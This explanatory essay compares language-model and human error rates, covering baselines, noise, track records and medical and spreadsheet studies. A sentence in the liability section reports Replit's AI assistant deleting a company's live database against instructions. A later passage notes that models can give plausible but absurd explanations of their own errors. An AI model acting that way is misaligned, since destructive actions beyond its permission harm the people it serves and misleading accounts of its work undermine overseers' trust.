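# Whether language models make more errors than human analysts given the same information, and the dispute over comparing models with random people

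## What a comparison of human and model errors measures

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the work that analysts do, including reading reports, pulling out figures, writing summaries and running statistics. Both make mistakes, so researchers have begun to give models and analysts the same documents, data and instructions and count the errors each makes. Readers still disagree about what these counts show, largely because they disagree about which humans the models should be compared with.

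The disagreement appears in an online forum thread titled *If you don't know the subject matter, how can you trust AI?*, where one user complains that a layperson cannot tell which 5% of answers are wrong when a model is 95% accurate. Someone answers that it depends on the error rate you would expect from a human, and the reply is, "But what if I consult domain experts?" The Content Wrangler's *When Humans Hallucinate* describes a similar dispute over a billboard, whose message was that you wouldn't hire an employee who was wrong 10% of the time, so you shouldn't trust AI. Christopher Noessel, an interaction designer, responded with opinion polls, including one in which 12% of Americans agreed that the Moon landing was staged. But the polls covered the general public, whereas the billboard was about an employee, whom an employer has chosen and can dismiss.

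Each side has a fair complaint. *Studies of Human Error Rate*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that debates about AI often leave out the human comparison group or assume it to be ideal. The billboard does this, since it gives no error rate for a good employee. The other side's complaint is that "humans" can mean almost anyone. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the company that makes Claude, on how often models hallucinate, or state something false with confidence. He said that it depends on how you measure it, but that he suspected models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though in more surprising ways.

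Model errors are hard to measure partly because a model can give different answers to the same request. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and usually drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Some variation remains even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting meant to make the model always take the most probable token. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines wants large language models to give consistent answers every time* reports that the start-up Thinking Machines identified server load as one cause.

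### Terms

The *error rate* is the share of items or outputs that are wrong when judged against a reference answer. If an analyst records the total debt of 200 companies from their annual reports and gets 6 figures wrong, the analyst's error rate is 3%.

The *reference answer* is the answer that the checker treats as correct, here the debt figure in the audited balance sheet. In other studies it is a fact the researchers built into simulated data, or an expert's verdict, which can be wrong. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) acknowledges that fallible human annotators made its "gold" labels, and that its accuracy scores are therefore perhaps better read as agreement with those annotators.

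A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task as the model. If the fund's five debt analysts each work through the 200 reports and get an average of 4% wrong, 4% is a human baseline. It is important to state who was tested and how, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to give the number of participants and any important difference between the people's test and the model's.

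A *random-human baseline* comes from people whom researchers recruit without regard to proven skill at the task, such as crowd workers. The fund would get one by paying fifty strangers on a gig-work site to read the same balance sheets. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a similar baseline, drawn from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A broad sample suits their aim of locating AI systems within the range of human cognitive ability, but it would be much less informative for the pension fund.

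*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, is at the other extreme. Its human participants were 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks. The organisers paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, which was therefore somewhat above what the average expert in the group achieved.

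*Equal information* means that people and the model receive the same material, instructions, tools and opportunity to check their work. In the debt exercise, both would get the full report with its footnotes, the same rule on whether leases count as debt, and time to recheck the figures. *TasteVal* came close to meeting this condition. It gave people and models the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding agent to run their experiments, although the people could not use AI to design an experiment or interpret its results. The condition can also fail unnoticed through contamination, when a model's training data already contain the test's answers.

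*Error severity* is how much harm or distortion an error causes, as distinct from how often errors occur. Rounding 4.16 billion to 4.2 billion does little damage, but reading thousands as millions overstates a company's debt a thousandfold. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a single accuracy figure hides this difference because it counts a formatting slip and a deleted file equally.

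The same figure also doesn't show *run-to-run variation*, the difference between a model's answers when someone repeats the same request. For example, a model might count a company's leases as debt in one run and leave them out in the next, given the same report and instruction. Rabanser and colleagues measure this variation by running each task several times, taking the share of successful runs, *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task that the system always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes half the time scores 0. Two systems that are both right 80% of the time can therefore score differently. One that always succeeds on the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 20 scores 1, while one with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.6², or 0.36. A manager could learn which 20 tasks not to give the first system, but any task given to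 the second might fail.

People's judgments also vary when they repeat a task. *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans* (2025), an essay on Daniel Miessler's website, supposes, without offering data, that a security expert who assessed the same target ten times over a few months would produce widely different assessments. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), annotators and a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, each scored the sections of research papers twice, and the correlation between the two rounds of rankings was 0.952 for the model and 0.891 for the people. A model can therefore be a more consistent judge than people, but not necessarily a better one, because it can repeat the same bias in every run. Asking it twice would not reveal such correlated errors, since both answers would be wrong on the same items.

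### An invented example and a real one

The numbers in this table are invented. A model, a group of random people and a group of trained analysts each process the same 1,000 items. Two of the model's errors cause 100 units of harm each, and every other error, by the model or either group, causes 1 unit.

| | Errors | Error rate | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60 | 6% | 58 × 1 + 2 × 100 = 258 |
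| Random people | 150 | 15% | 150 × 1 = 150 |
| Trained analysts | 40 | 4% | 40 × 1 = 40 |

The model makes fewer than half as many errors as the random people, but its errors cost 72% more. A company selling the model could accurately report only the first result, and a critic only the second. The trained analysts do better than the model on both measures.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) calculates risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its expected severity when it happens. The model has an error probability of 0.06 and an average error severity of 4.3 units, so its risk is about 0.26 units per item, compared with 0.15 for the random people and 0.04 for the analysts.

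If each of the model's two bad errors is given a weight of 46 units, the model and the random people tie at 150. At any lower weight, the model also does better on the weighted total. It does worse than the analysts at any weight, because its 58 ordinary errors alone add up to more than the analysts' 40. More careful counting therefore can't settle the comparison with random people until someone decides how much weight to give a bad error.

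Rare errors are also hard to measure. If the model's true rate of serious errors is two in a thousand, about one in seven tests of this size would contain none by chance. The model's 60 errors would then add up to 60 units of harm, and they would look far less harmful than the random people's errors.

A study from a hospital in Shiyan, China, gives a real example of quality ratings and error counts ranking models and physicians differently. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had two models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5.1, write the senior physician's first ward-round record from the early case notes of 256 patients with acute poisoning. Three senior emergency physicians scored these records and the physician-written originals from the hospital's files without knowing who or what had written each one. For overall quality, DeepSeek's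 records averaged 24.14 out of 25, the originals 23.86 and GPT-5.1's 23.30. But DeepSeek also made the most errors, averaging 2.56 per record, compared with 2.31 for GPT-5.1 and 1.38 for the physicians. Most of the gap between the models and the physicians came from omissions, such as leaving out changes in vital signs.

The evidence on severity is weaker. The average harm score per error was nearly the same for all three, but 8 of DeepSeek's records, 5 of GPT-5.1's and 2 of the physicians' had the potential for permanent harm or worse. Zhu and colleagues report a *p*-value of .02 for that difference, but a standard chi-square test on the three counts gives about .16, and 15 records are too few to settle whether the difference is due to chance. Each model also wrote each record only once, so the study could not measure variation between runs.

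### The date on a result

Any published error rate describes one model, with one set of instructions and tools, at one date, and often the model is no longer the best available when the paper appears. Zhu and colleagues generated all the models' records in the last week of November 2025 and published at the end of June 2026. That is a short delay for this literature, but by then OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

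*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the models that researchers test fall behind the best ones available, using 18,574 evaluations of language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. In the median paper, the tested model scored 10.45 points lower, roughly 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full text give the test date, and the researchers had to estimate the rest. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Slow publication is only part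 of the cause, because some researchers test a cheap model, such as GPT-4o-mini, when a stronger model from the same family is already available.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average time from the release of the newest model a study names to the study's publication rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 in the second quarter of 2026. For the median randomised trial, usually the most trusted design, it was 21 months. Trials differed from other kinds of study in that 62% of them tested a model family that its developer had discontinued. The few that tested a family still in development were no further behind than other studies, which suggests that the longer delay is not simply because trials are slow.

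*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) separates historical measurement from current inference. A finding about GPT-5.1 in November 2025 remains valid for that model, but becomes unreliable when restated as a finding about AI. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts draw their conclusions about "AI" as a category. Findings also age at different speeds. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability, which includes consistency from run to run, had improved much less than accuracy. An old error rate may therefore go out of date sooner than an old finding that a model's answers vary.

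### Three positions

Better measurement would narrow the dispute but not end it, because people also disagree about what the comparison is for. Some would judge a model against the people who do the work. One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard* gives a practical version of this, comparing the model with the best human who is actually able to help, though many people have no one available. Others would judge a model against known experts, whose skill other people have had the chance to check. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, takes a related approach by examining AI expertise through the factors people consider before they rely on a human expert. A third group would not rank models and humans at all, because they think the two make different kinds of errors. According to *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*,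 on the blog Schneier on Security, people tend to make mistakes at the edges of what they know and often admit ignorance there, while a model's mistakes come at seemingly random times and on any subject.

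## The case for judging models against the people who do the work

On this view, a model's error rate matters only in comparison with the error rate of whoever would otherwise do the job. Suppose the pension fund decides not to let a model read its 200 annual reports. The fund's own debt analysts will read them instead, and they get about 4% of the figures wrong, so the fund has exchanged the model's errors for theirs. Learning that the model is worse than the country's best debt analyst doesn't help the fund, because she works for somebody else and probably wasn't available.

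Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls this the "Best Available Human" standard. When he proposed it on One Useful Thing in October 2023, his main examples were a start-up's co-founder and a management coach. He expected a good human mentor to do better than GPT-4, but most people with a business idea don't have one. The standard can also count against a model. Mollick thought the models of 2023 could not yet handle education, health care or mental health well or safely, although many people have no professional to turn to in these fields. Bad advice from a model can leave them worse off than no advice at all.

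### How often competent people make mistakes

This argument matters because competent people regularly make errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) puts the usual human error rate at 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial actions, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of code. In four large sets of industrial code inspections, 1.9% to 3.7% of lines contained an error. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets with errors in an average of 3.9% of cells.

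Small error rates add up quickly when a result depends on many steps. If each formula in a spreadsheet has the same independent chance *e* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in *N* formulas is 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ. Panko (2008) shows in *Thinking is Bad* that, at an error rate of 2% per formula, a spreadsheet with 10 formulas has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with 100 formulas has an 87% chance. Spreadsheets in real use fit this pattern. Inspectors who spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets found errors in 94% of them.

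The share of spreadsheets with errors depends on which errors count. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, lists an audit by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand in which 91% of 23 spreadsheets were off by at least 5%. In another audit, only 11% of 273 spreadsheets had errors large enough to require extra tax. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper about spreadsheets in company accounts, cites two professional auditors whose independent figures suggest that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors.

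The error rate also depends on who does the work and whether they work alone, as two sets of experiments in Panko's 2000 review illustrate.

| Experiment | Who built the spreadsheets | People | Spreadsheets with an error | Cells wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Undergraduates, alone | 102 | 35% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | MBA students with little or no experience, alone | 26 | 35% | 2.1% |
| 1999 | MBA students with at least 250 hours' experience, alone | 17 | 24% | 1.1% |
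| 2000 | Undergraduates, alone | 35 | 86% | 4.6% |
| 2000 | Undergraduates, in groups of three | 45 | 27% | 1.0% |

Panko reports no significant difference between the three groups in the 1999 experiment, but with only 17 experienced builders it could easily have missed a real one. The experienced builders' rate of wrong cells was half that of the undergraduates, which agrees with the 2016 review's finding that experience at best roughly halves errors. Working in threes helped more, cutting the share of wrong cells by almost four-fifths. An employer whose spreadsheets normally go through a team should therefore compare a model with the team rather than with one person.

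People are also poor judges of their own accuracy. In another experiment Panko describes, students who had just built a spreadsheet estimated the chance that they had made an error. Their median estimate was 10%, but 86% of them had made one. A manager who relies on the staff's impressions will probably overestimate human accuracy when setting a baseline. Borrowing a figure from Panko would be just as wrong, because no model attempted these tasks, and a model's 3% on some other test is not comparable with the 3.9% from the laboratory.

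### Noise and averaging

Competent people can also reach very different answers from the same file. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this noise, which Sibony's website defines as "variability in judgments that should be identical". They measured it at an insurance company by asking underwriters, who set premiums, to price the same cases.

In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman measures disagreement between underwriters by taking two at random and dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. Premiums of $8,000 and $14,000, for example, differ by $6,000 and average $11,000, which gives 55%. Executives expected about 10%, but Kahneman reports 50%, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a median of 55% for underwriters and 43% for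 the claims adjusters who decide payouts. Criminal sentencing is similarly noisy. In a study described in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, and the average sentence was seven years.

Noise is useful evidence here because we can measure it without a reference answer. Whatever the right premium is, the two underwriters' errors must add up to at least the $6,000 difference between their premiums, so their average error is at least $3,000.

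Averaging the answers partly cancels out errors of this kind. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) uses this to explain how a model that only imitates people could outperform them. In the invented example below, five analysts estimate a quantity whose true value is 100.

| The five estimates | Their average | Average of the five squared errors | Squared error of the average |
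|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 90, 105, 115, 120 | 102 | 230 | 4 |
| 110, 120, 135, 145, 150 | 132 | 1,250 | 1,024 |

In both rows, averaging reduces the squared error by 226, which is the variance of the estimates, or their average squared distance from their own mean. The remaining error comes from bias, the error that the analysts have in common. They have almost none in the first row, and the average of 102 is closer to the truth than any single estimate. In the second row every estimate is 30 higher, and the analyst who said 110 is much closer to the truth than the average of 132. Measured by squared error, the average always does at least as well as the typical analyst, but it can do much worse than the best one.

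Cunningham distinguishes several meanings of "superhuman". A model is superhuman in the weak sense if its squared error is no larger than the average of the individual people's squared errors, and in the strong sense if it is no larger than the best person's. An employer who would otherwise give the work to ordinary staff only needs a model that meets the weak definition.

A language model gets this benefit only if its answer is close to the centre of what people would say. A model that had learned the first row's five estimates perfectly and then drew one at random would have an expected squared error of 230, the same as an analyst picked at random. Averaging several runs would bring its answer closer to the centre. Setting the temperature to zero would also remove most of the randomness, but the model would then tend to give the most common answer, which may be some way from the average.

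The text that models learn from is also an uneven sample of people. Cunningham points out that people tend to write about what they know, so a model may answer a question about water as a hydrologist would. Unfortunately, it may also answer a question about astrology as an astrologer would. In 2023 Cunningham found little clear evidence that models outperformed people through any of these mechanisms. One reason was that many tests use human labels as the reference answers, so they can't show that a model is better than the people who wrote the labels.

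There is some evidence that models are less noisy than people. NTU's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises a 2025 study by Yuanjun Feng, Vivek Choudhary and Yash Raj Shrestha, who gave people and leading models the same decision problems. The models often matched people's accuracy and were far more consistent when given the same scenario again. But small changes to the scenario often shifted the models' answers more than people's. This would matter to an insurer, because two applications are rarely worded identically. A model could give the same answer every time a case was repeated and still set very different premiums for two similar customers.

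The idea that a consistent procedure can beat an expert is much older than language models. Starting with the psychologist Paul Meehl in the 1950s, researchers compared experts' judgments with simple statistical rules. Cunningham, citing a 1991 review by Camerer and Johnson, says that linear regression did better than experts at clinical judgments based on a small number of cues. Linear regression multiplies each cue, such as a test score, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Two patients with the same scores therefore always get the same prediction, whereas the underwriters could not guarantee their customers that consistency.

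This is a good precedent for comparing a machine with the professionals who would otherwise make the judgment, but it doesn't carry over fully to language models. Cunningham notes that the early results apply where there are few cues compared with the number of past cases, and that computers took another 70 years to match people on many other judgments. A regression gets its weights from recorded outcomes, such as which patients recovered, whereas a language model learns mostly from what people wrote, so it can pick up a bias the writers shared.

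### Reddit physicians against ChatGPT

Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, advises anyone who reads that an AI has outperformed a human to check how well the human did. His example is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), which used 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer the public's questions. Ayers and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, when it ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals judged each pair of replies without being told which was which.

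The evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 comparisons. They rated the quality of 27.2% of the physicians' replies as less than acceptable, compared with 2.6% of the chatbot's. The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. Collins downloaded the replies and found the physicians strikingly curt. One answered a question about arm pain when sneezing with "The answer simply is no", and another advised a person worried about cancer to "stop googling".

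For someone who posts on that forum, this is a fair comparison. They get whatever a volunteer has time to type, even if the same physician gives fuller answers in a clinic. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, suggests that models express more empathy partly because they are not short of time or emotionally exhausted. Someone comparing medical knowledge would have to correct for the physicians' lack of time, but someone choosing where to send a question would not, because it affects the answers they would get.

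These replies, however, are a weak baseline for physicians in general. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers, and Ayers and colleagues used only their first reply. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) found that 12 of the 195 physician replies asked for more information. Asking for more information is a sensible way to begin a consultation, but the evaluators had to score these replies as finished answers.

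Length may also have helped the chatbot, since *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer replies tend to get higher ratings for compassion. Ayers and colleagues checked for this and found that evaluators still preferred the chatbot in 62.0% of comparisons with the longest quarter of physicians' replies. But some replies in that quarter were only about 62 words long, far shorter than the chatbot's average. The evaluators were also co-authors of the study, and they did not separately check the replies for accuracy, so the study did not measure an error rate.

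Later studies have confirmed the preference for the chatbot's replies, but they have not used a better baseline. Ruben and colleagues showed 65 of the same exchanges to 1,454 people recruited online, who rated the chatbot's replies higher for both empathy and quality, whether or not they believed a physician had written them. Trained students, who did not know who had written each reply, rated the physicians' replies as much more hurried, at 2.42 on a three-point scale compared with 1.11 for the chatbot's. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that AI scored higher on empathy in 13 of 15 studies, but all of them assessed only text.

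Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, used a stronger baseline, working oncologists. They collected 4,257 real text-message consultations with 17 oncologists in China and had GPT-4 answer the same patients' questions. A panel of oncologists then looked for errors in both sets of replies.

| What the patient wanted | Consultations | GPT-4 replies with an error | Physicians' replies with an error |
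|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of symptoms or results | 2,364 | 180 (7.6%) | 117 (4.9%) |
| A decision about treatment | 1,893 | 59 (3.1%) | 38 (2.0%) |

Bai and colleagues report a significant difference in accuracy only for treatment decisions, but a standard chi-square test on these counts gives a *p*-value of about .03 for treatment decisions and below .001 for explanations, so the physicians' advantage is clearer for explanations. A panel of 20 cancer patients rated 93% of the physicians' replies about treatment as at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 51% of GPT-4's.

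GPT-4 was a stronger model than GPT-3.5, yet it did worse against these oncologists than GPT-3.5 did against the Reddit volunteers. The change of baseline may not fully explain this, since the questions and rating scales also differed. The comparison may also make physicians look better than they are, because only 17 of the 60 oncologists Bai and colleagues invited took part, and those 17 supplied their own records.

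### The missing comparison group

Researchers rarely test the people who would otherwise do the work, which is the main weakness of this view. They usually test people they can recruit or whose work is already public, such as forum volunteers instead of a clinic's physicians, or crowd workers instead of trained coders. A hospital that wants a model to draft messages to patients would learn little from a comparison with volunteers on r/AskDocs, because its own physicians can read the patient's record and may have known the patient for years.

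People who publicly compare models with humans often do not say which humans they mean. Dario Amodei did not when he told Anthropic's developer event in May 2025 that models probably hallucinate less than humans. Business Today mentions internal tests in which Claude 3.5 beat people on factual quizzes, but it gives no scores and does not describe the people.

Models hallucinate in more surprising ways than people, as Amodei acknowledged, and this is a problem even when the baseline is right. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, whereas a model can do well on one problem and fail on another much like it. Its example is a sum about picking kiwis, with the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. In 2025, researchers from Apple found that every model they tested did substantially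 worse when problems contained such details. Newer models may well ignore these details, but employers still face the general problem. A firm's checks are usually designed around the mistakes its staff make, so they may miss a model's mistakes even if the model makes fewer.

Supporters of the view can reply that researchers who have tested the wrong people should test the right ones. A hospital could have a model answer messages that its own physicians have already answered, then ask reviewers to count the errors without knowing who wrote what. Zhu and colleagues did much the same with ward-round records in Shiyan. Without the comparison, the hospital would still have to decide who answers the messages. It would probably do so by imagining an ideal physician rather than the range of physicians it has, a habit Collins describes in people discussing whether AI should replace human judgment.

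This reply limits what one test can establish, because a model that makes fewer errors than one fund's analysts may make more than another's. Each fund would need to run its own test and repeat it when its staff or the model changes.

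## The case that trust belongs to known experts, not random people

The pension fund's manager doesn't recheck every debt figure. The manager relies on an analyst whose earlier figures have mostly held up, and who sometimes comes back an hour later to correct one. Critics of the random-human baseline think a model has to earn this kind of reliance, and that beating strangers does not earn it. Their argument has six steps:

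1. When we use someone's work without redoing it, we rely on a particular person.
2. This is reasonable only if we have evidence that the person is skilled and tends to notice and repair mistakes.
3. We have no such evidence about a person picked at random.
4. So we have no good reason to rely on that person's work.
5. Doing better than someone we have no reason to rely on is not in itself a reason for reliance.
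6. So the fact that a model makes fewer errors than random people gives us no reason to rely on it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it counts only against advertising models by comparing them with random people, not against using them. Suppose a model gets 1% of the fund's debt figures wrong and strangers get 15% wrong. The strangers' error rate adds nothing to the case for the model, which would be just as useful if they had got 40% wrong. The model's own 1% error rate may still be an excellent reason to use it.

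The second premise is the easiest to dispute, since people rely on strangers every day, including whichever pharmacist is on duty. A defender can reply that a regulator and the pharmacy have already collected the evidence, by licensing the pharmacist and checking the licence. But then people could trust a model on the same basis, if someone collected the right evidence about it.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

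The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson who can't judge a subject directly can choose between two experts who disagree about it. If a stranger states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, for example, it matters whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old child. Goldman lists five sources of evidence about experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

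Arguments can help even a listener who can't fully follow them. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the listener has some reason to think that the first knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, because a well-coached witness has both. They are even poorer signs in a language model, which can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. A model's cited sources are more useful, because a layperson can sometimes open them and check whether they contain the figure the model gave.

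Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they don't judge independently. Suppose an expert accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If a claim has an even chance of being true, the expert's acceptance triples the odds and raises the probability to 75%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently accepts the claim, the odds triple again and the probability rises to 90%. But a follower who repeats whatever the first expert says would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so the probability stays at 75%. Goldman shows that the same holds for a follower who agrees with the expert only some of the time, if the follower is as likely to agree when the claim is false as when it is true.

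This is a serious problem for anyone who checks one model's answer by asking another. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found that different model families gave the same correct answers and also made identical errors on the hardest questions. Overlapping training data could explain this, though the study could not identify the cause. The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. Even if Coady is right, asking a second model does not expose an error that both models make.

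Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award a degree certify that its holder has mastered what they consider fundamental. The closest equivalent for a model is a score on an exam or benchmark, but an average score gives little guidance about whether the model will answer a particular question correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition. From that score alone, a reader would estimate the same chance of success on the competition's easiest problem as on its hardest.

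A layperson can often find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A language model's developer has a product to sell and often publishes the model's test scores, so a buyer should give more weight to scores from someone who has nothing to gain from them.

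Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A layperson can check an expert's track record without sharing the expertise, because many claims become easy to check later. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one occurs. Likewise, a driver who can't diagnose an engine can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked.

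A layperson can check a model's answers in the same way, without knowing how the model arrived at them. This bears on an objection in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, where the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. He expects them to lose confidence in such a doctor, however good the explanations sound. In one of his group's experiments, 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources. The models often reached conclusions similar to people's, but their justifications reflected patterns in language, while people referred to outside facts and experience.

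It makes sense to ask where someone's knowledge came from when there is no record of results. But if this doctor had diagnosed 5,000 patients and later tests had confirmed nearly all the diagnoses, that record would be better evidence of the doctor's accuracy than the lack of experience. The lack of experience would still be a reason to worry about patients unlike those 5,000.

### What a track record is worth

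An employer can use an analyst's record to estimate their error rate. If the employer initially considers every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior), the expected error rate after *e* errors in *n* checked reports is (*e* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For an analyst with 10 errors in 500 checked reports, that is 11/502, or about 2.2%.

Suppose a model has the same record, and its developer replaces it with a new version. The old results are still relevant, but the manager doesn't know how much the model has changed, so she counts them at a tenth of their weight. This leaves the equivalent of 1 error in 50 reports, and an expected error rate of 2/52, or about 3.8%.

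| | Evidence | Expected error rate | Range with a 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | None | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| Known analyst | 10 errors in 500 | 2.2% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| New model version, old record at a tenth | 1 error in 50 | 3.8% | 0.5% to 10.4% |
| Model version with its own long test | 100 errors in 5,000 | 2.0% | 1.6% to 2.4% |

The analyst and both model versions have the same observed error rate of 2%. The new version's estimate is higher only because there is less evidence to outweigh the pessimistic starting assumption. The new version could well be better than the analyst, but the manager can't rule out an error rate of 10%. If the fund checked another 450 of the new version's reports and found 9 errors, the two estimates would be identical again.

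The tenth is an assumption. The old record might deserve most of its weight after a minor update and almost none after a complete retraining. Goldman similarly argues that people trained by proven experts probably have comparable knowledge, although some teachers pass on their skills better than others. An analyst's skill also changes, but usually slowly enough for a manager to notice, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight.

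The 50% error rate expected of a stranger comes only from the uniform prior, and a random-human baseline can correct it. If strangers average a 15% error rate on balance sheets, 15% is a much better guess for the next stranger than 50%. But the baseline doesn't give the manager a track record for any particular stranger or for the model.

A record is also only as reliable as the test that produced it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) had twelve models do a medical assessment task three times each. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed outright on at least one run. Anyone who saw only a good run would have ranked them among the best. Five hundred reports processed in one batch might therefore be much weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, because the calculation treats each report as a separate trial.

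The critics also want evidence that an analyst corrects mistakes, which a count of errors in finished work doesn't measure separately. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept that making a model double-check its work helps somewhat, but warn that the model can also explain its errors in ways that sound plausible but are absurd.

### Liability and reputation

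A known analyst also has a reason to check a doubtful figure before sending it, because a mistake could lead to dismissal or a lawsuit. Someone who deleted a company's live database against instructions, as Replit's AI assistant did in 2025, might struggle to find another job. A model has no career to protect, so any such care has to come from how its developer trained it or from the people who use it.

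Companies are still liable for information their chatbots provide, according to a 2024 decision by a British Columbia tribunal that Rabanser and colleagues cite. A customer who receives wrong information may therefore have a claim against the company whether a person or a chatbot gave it. This gives the company a financial reason to test the chatbot, but the fear of consequences now affects the managers who decide how much to test, rather than the person checking an individual answer.

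Concern for reputation can also make experts less accurate. Goldman's example is an expert witness whom defence lawyers hire regularly and whose future work depends on testifying strongly for the defence. An analyst whose bonus depends on optimistic forecasts has a similar incentive. Reputation is good evidence of accuracy only where the people who decide an expert's future can tell whether the expert was right.

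### Why it matters where errors fall

An analyst and a model with the same error rate can require very different amounts of checking. Suppose each gets 8 of the fund's 200 debt figures wrong. Six of the analyst's errors are in the 40 companies with the most complicated leases, while the model's errors are equally likely to be in any company. If a colleague rechecks those 40 companies and catches every error there, 2 of the analyst's errors will remain, compared with an average of 6.4 of the model's. To reduce the model's expected total to 2, the colleague would have to recheck 150 companies.

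Schneier and Sanders think this is roughly how people and models differ. People also make more errors when they are tired or distracted, and institutions have designed their checks accordingly. Casinos rotate their dealers, for example, and hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery. In contrast, a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it would be equally confident in both cases.

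They also acknowledge that small changes in wording can alter people's answers to an opinion poll, just as they can alter a model's answers. Users can check a model by asking it the same question many times in slightly different ways and combining the answers, which people would not tolerate. They argue from examples and don't measure how errors are distributed.

In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans examines a table about smartphones that OpenAI had used to advertise Deep Research, its tool for writing research reports. The table listed Apple's share of the Japanese market as 69%. One of its two sources had not shown that figure for at least a year, and the other led back to a survey that put Apple at 36%. A Japanese regulator's survey put the share at about 47%.

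Evans concludes that it doesn't matter how many mistakes a table contains, because a reader who can't tell which figures are wrong has to check them all. A model that got 91% of the figures right instead of 85% would not help. This is convincing at those accuracy rates, but not at much higher ones. If each figure in a table of 20 has an independent 15% chance of being wrong, the whole table is correct only about 4% of the time. At 0.1% per figure, it is correct 98% of the time, and many readers would reasonably use it unchecked. They already use spreadsheets made by people, and nearly all the spreadsheets in the inspections that Panko reviewed contained errors.

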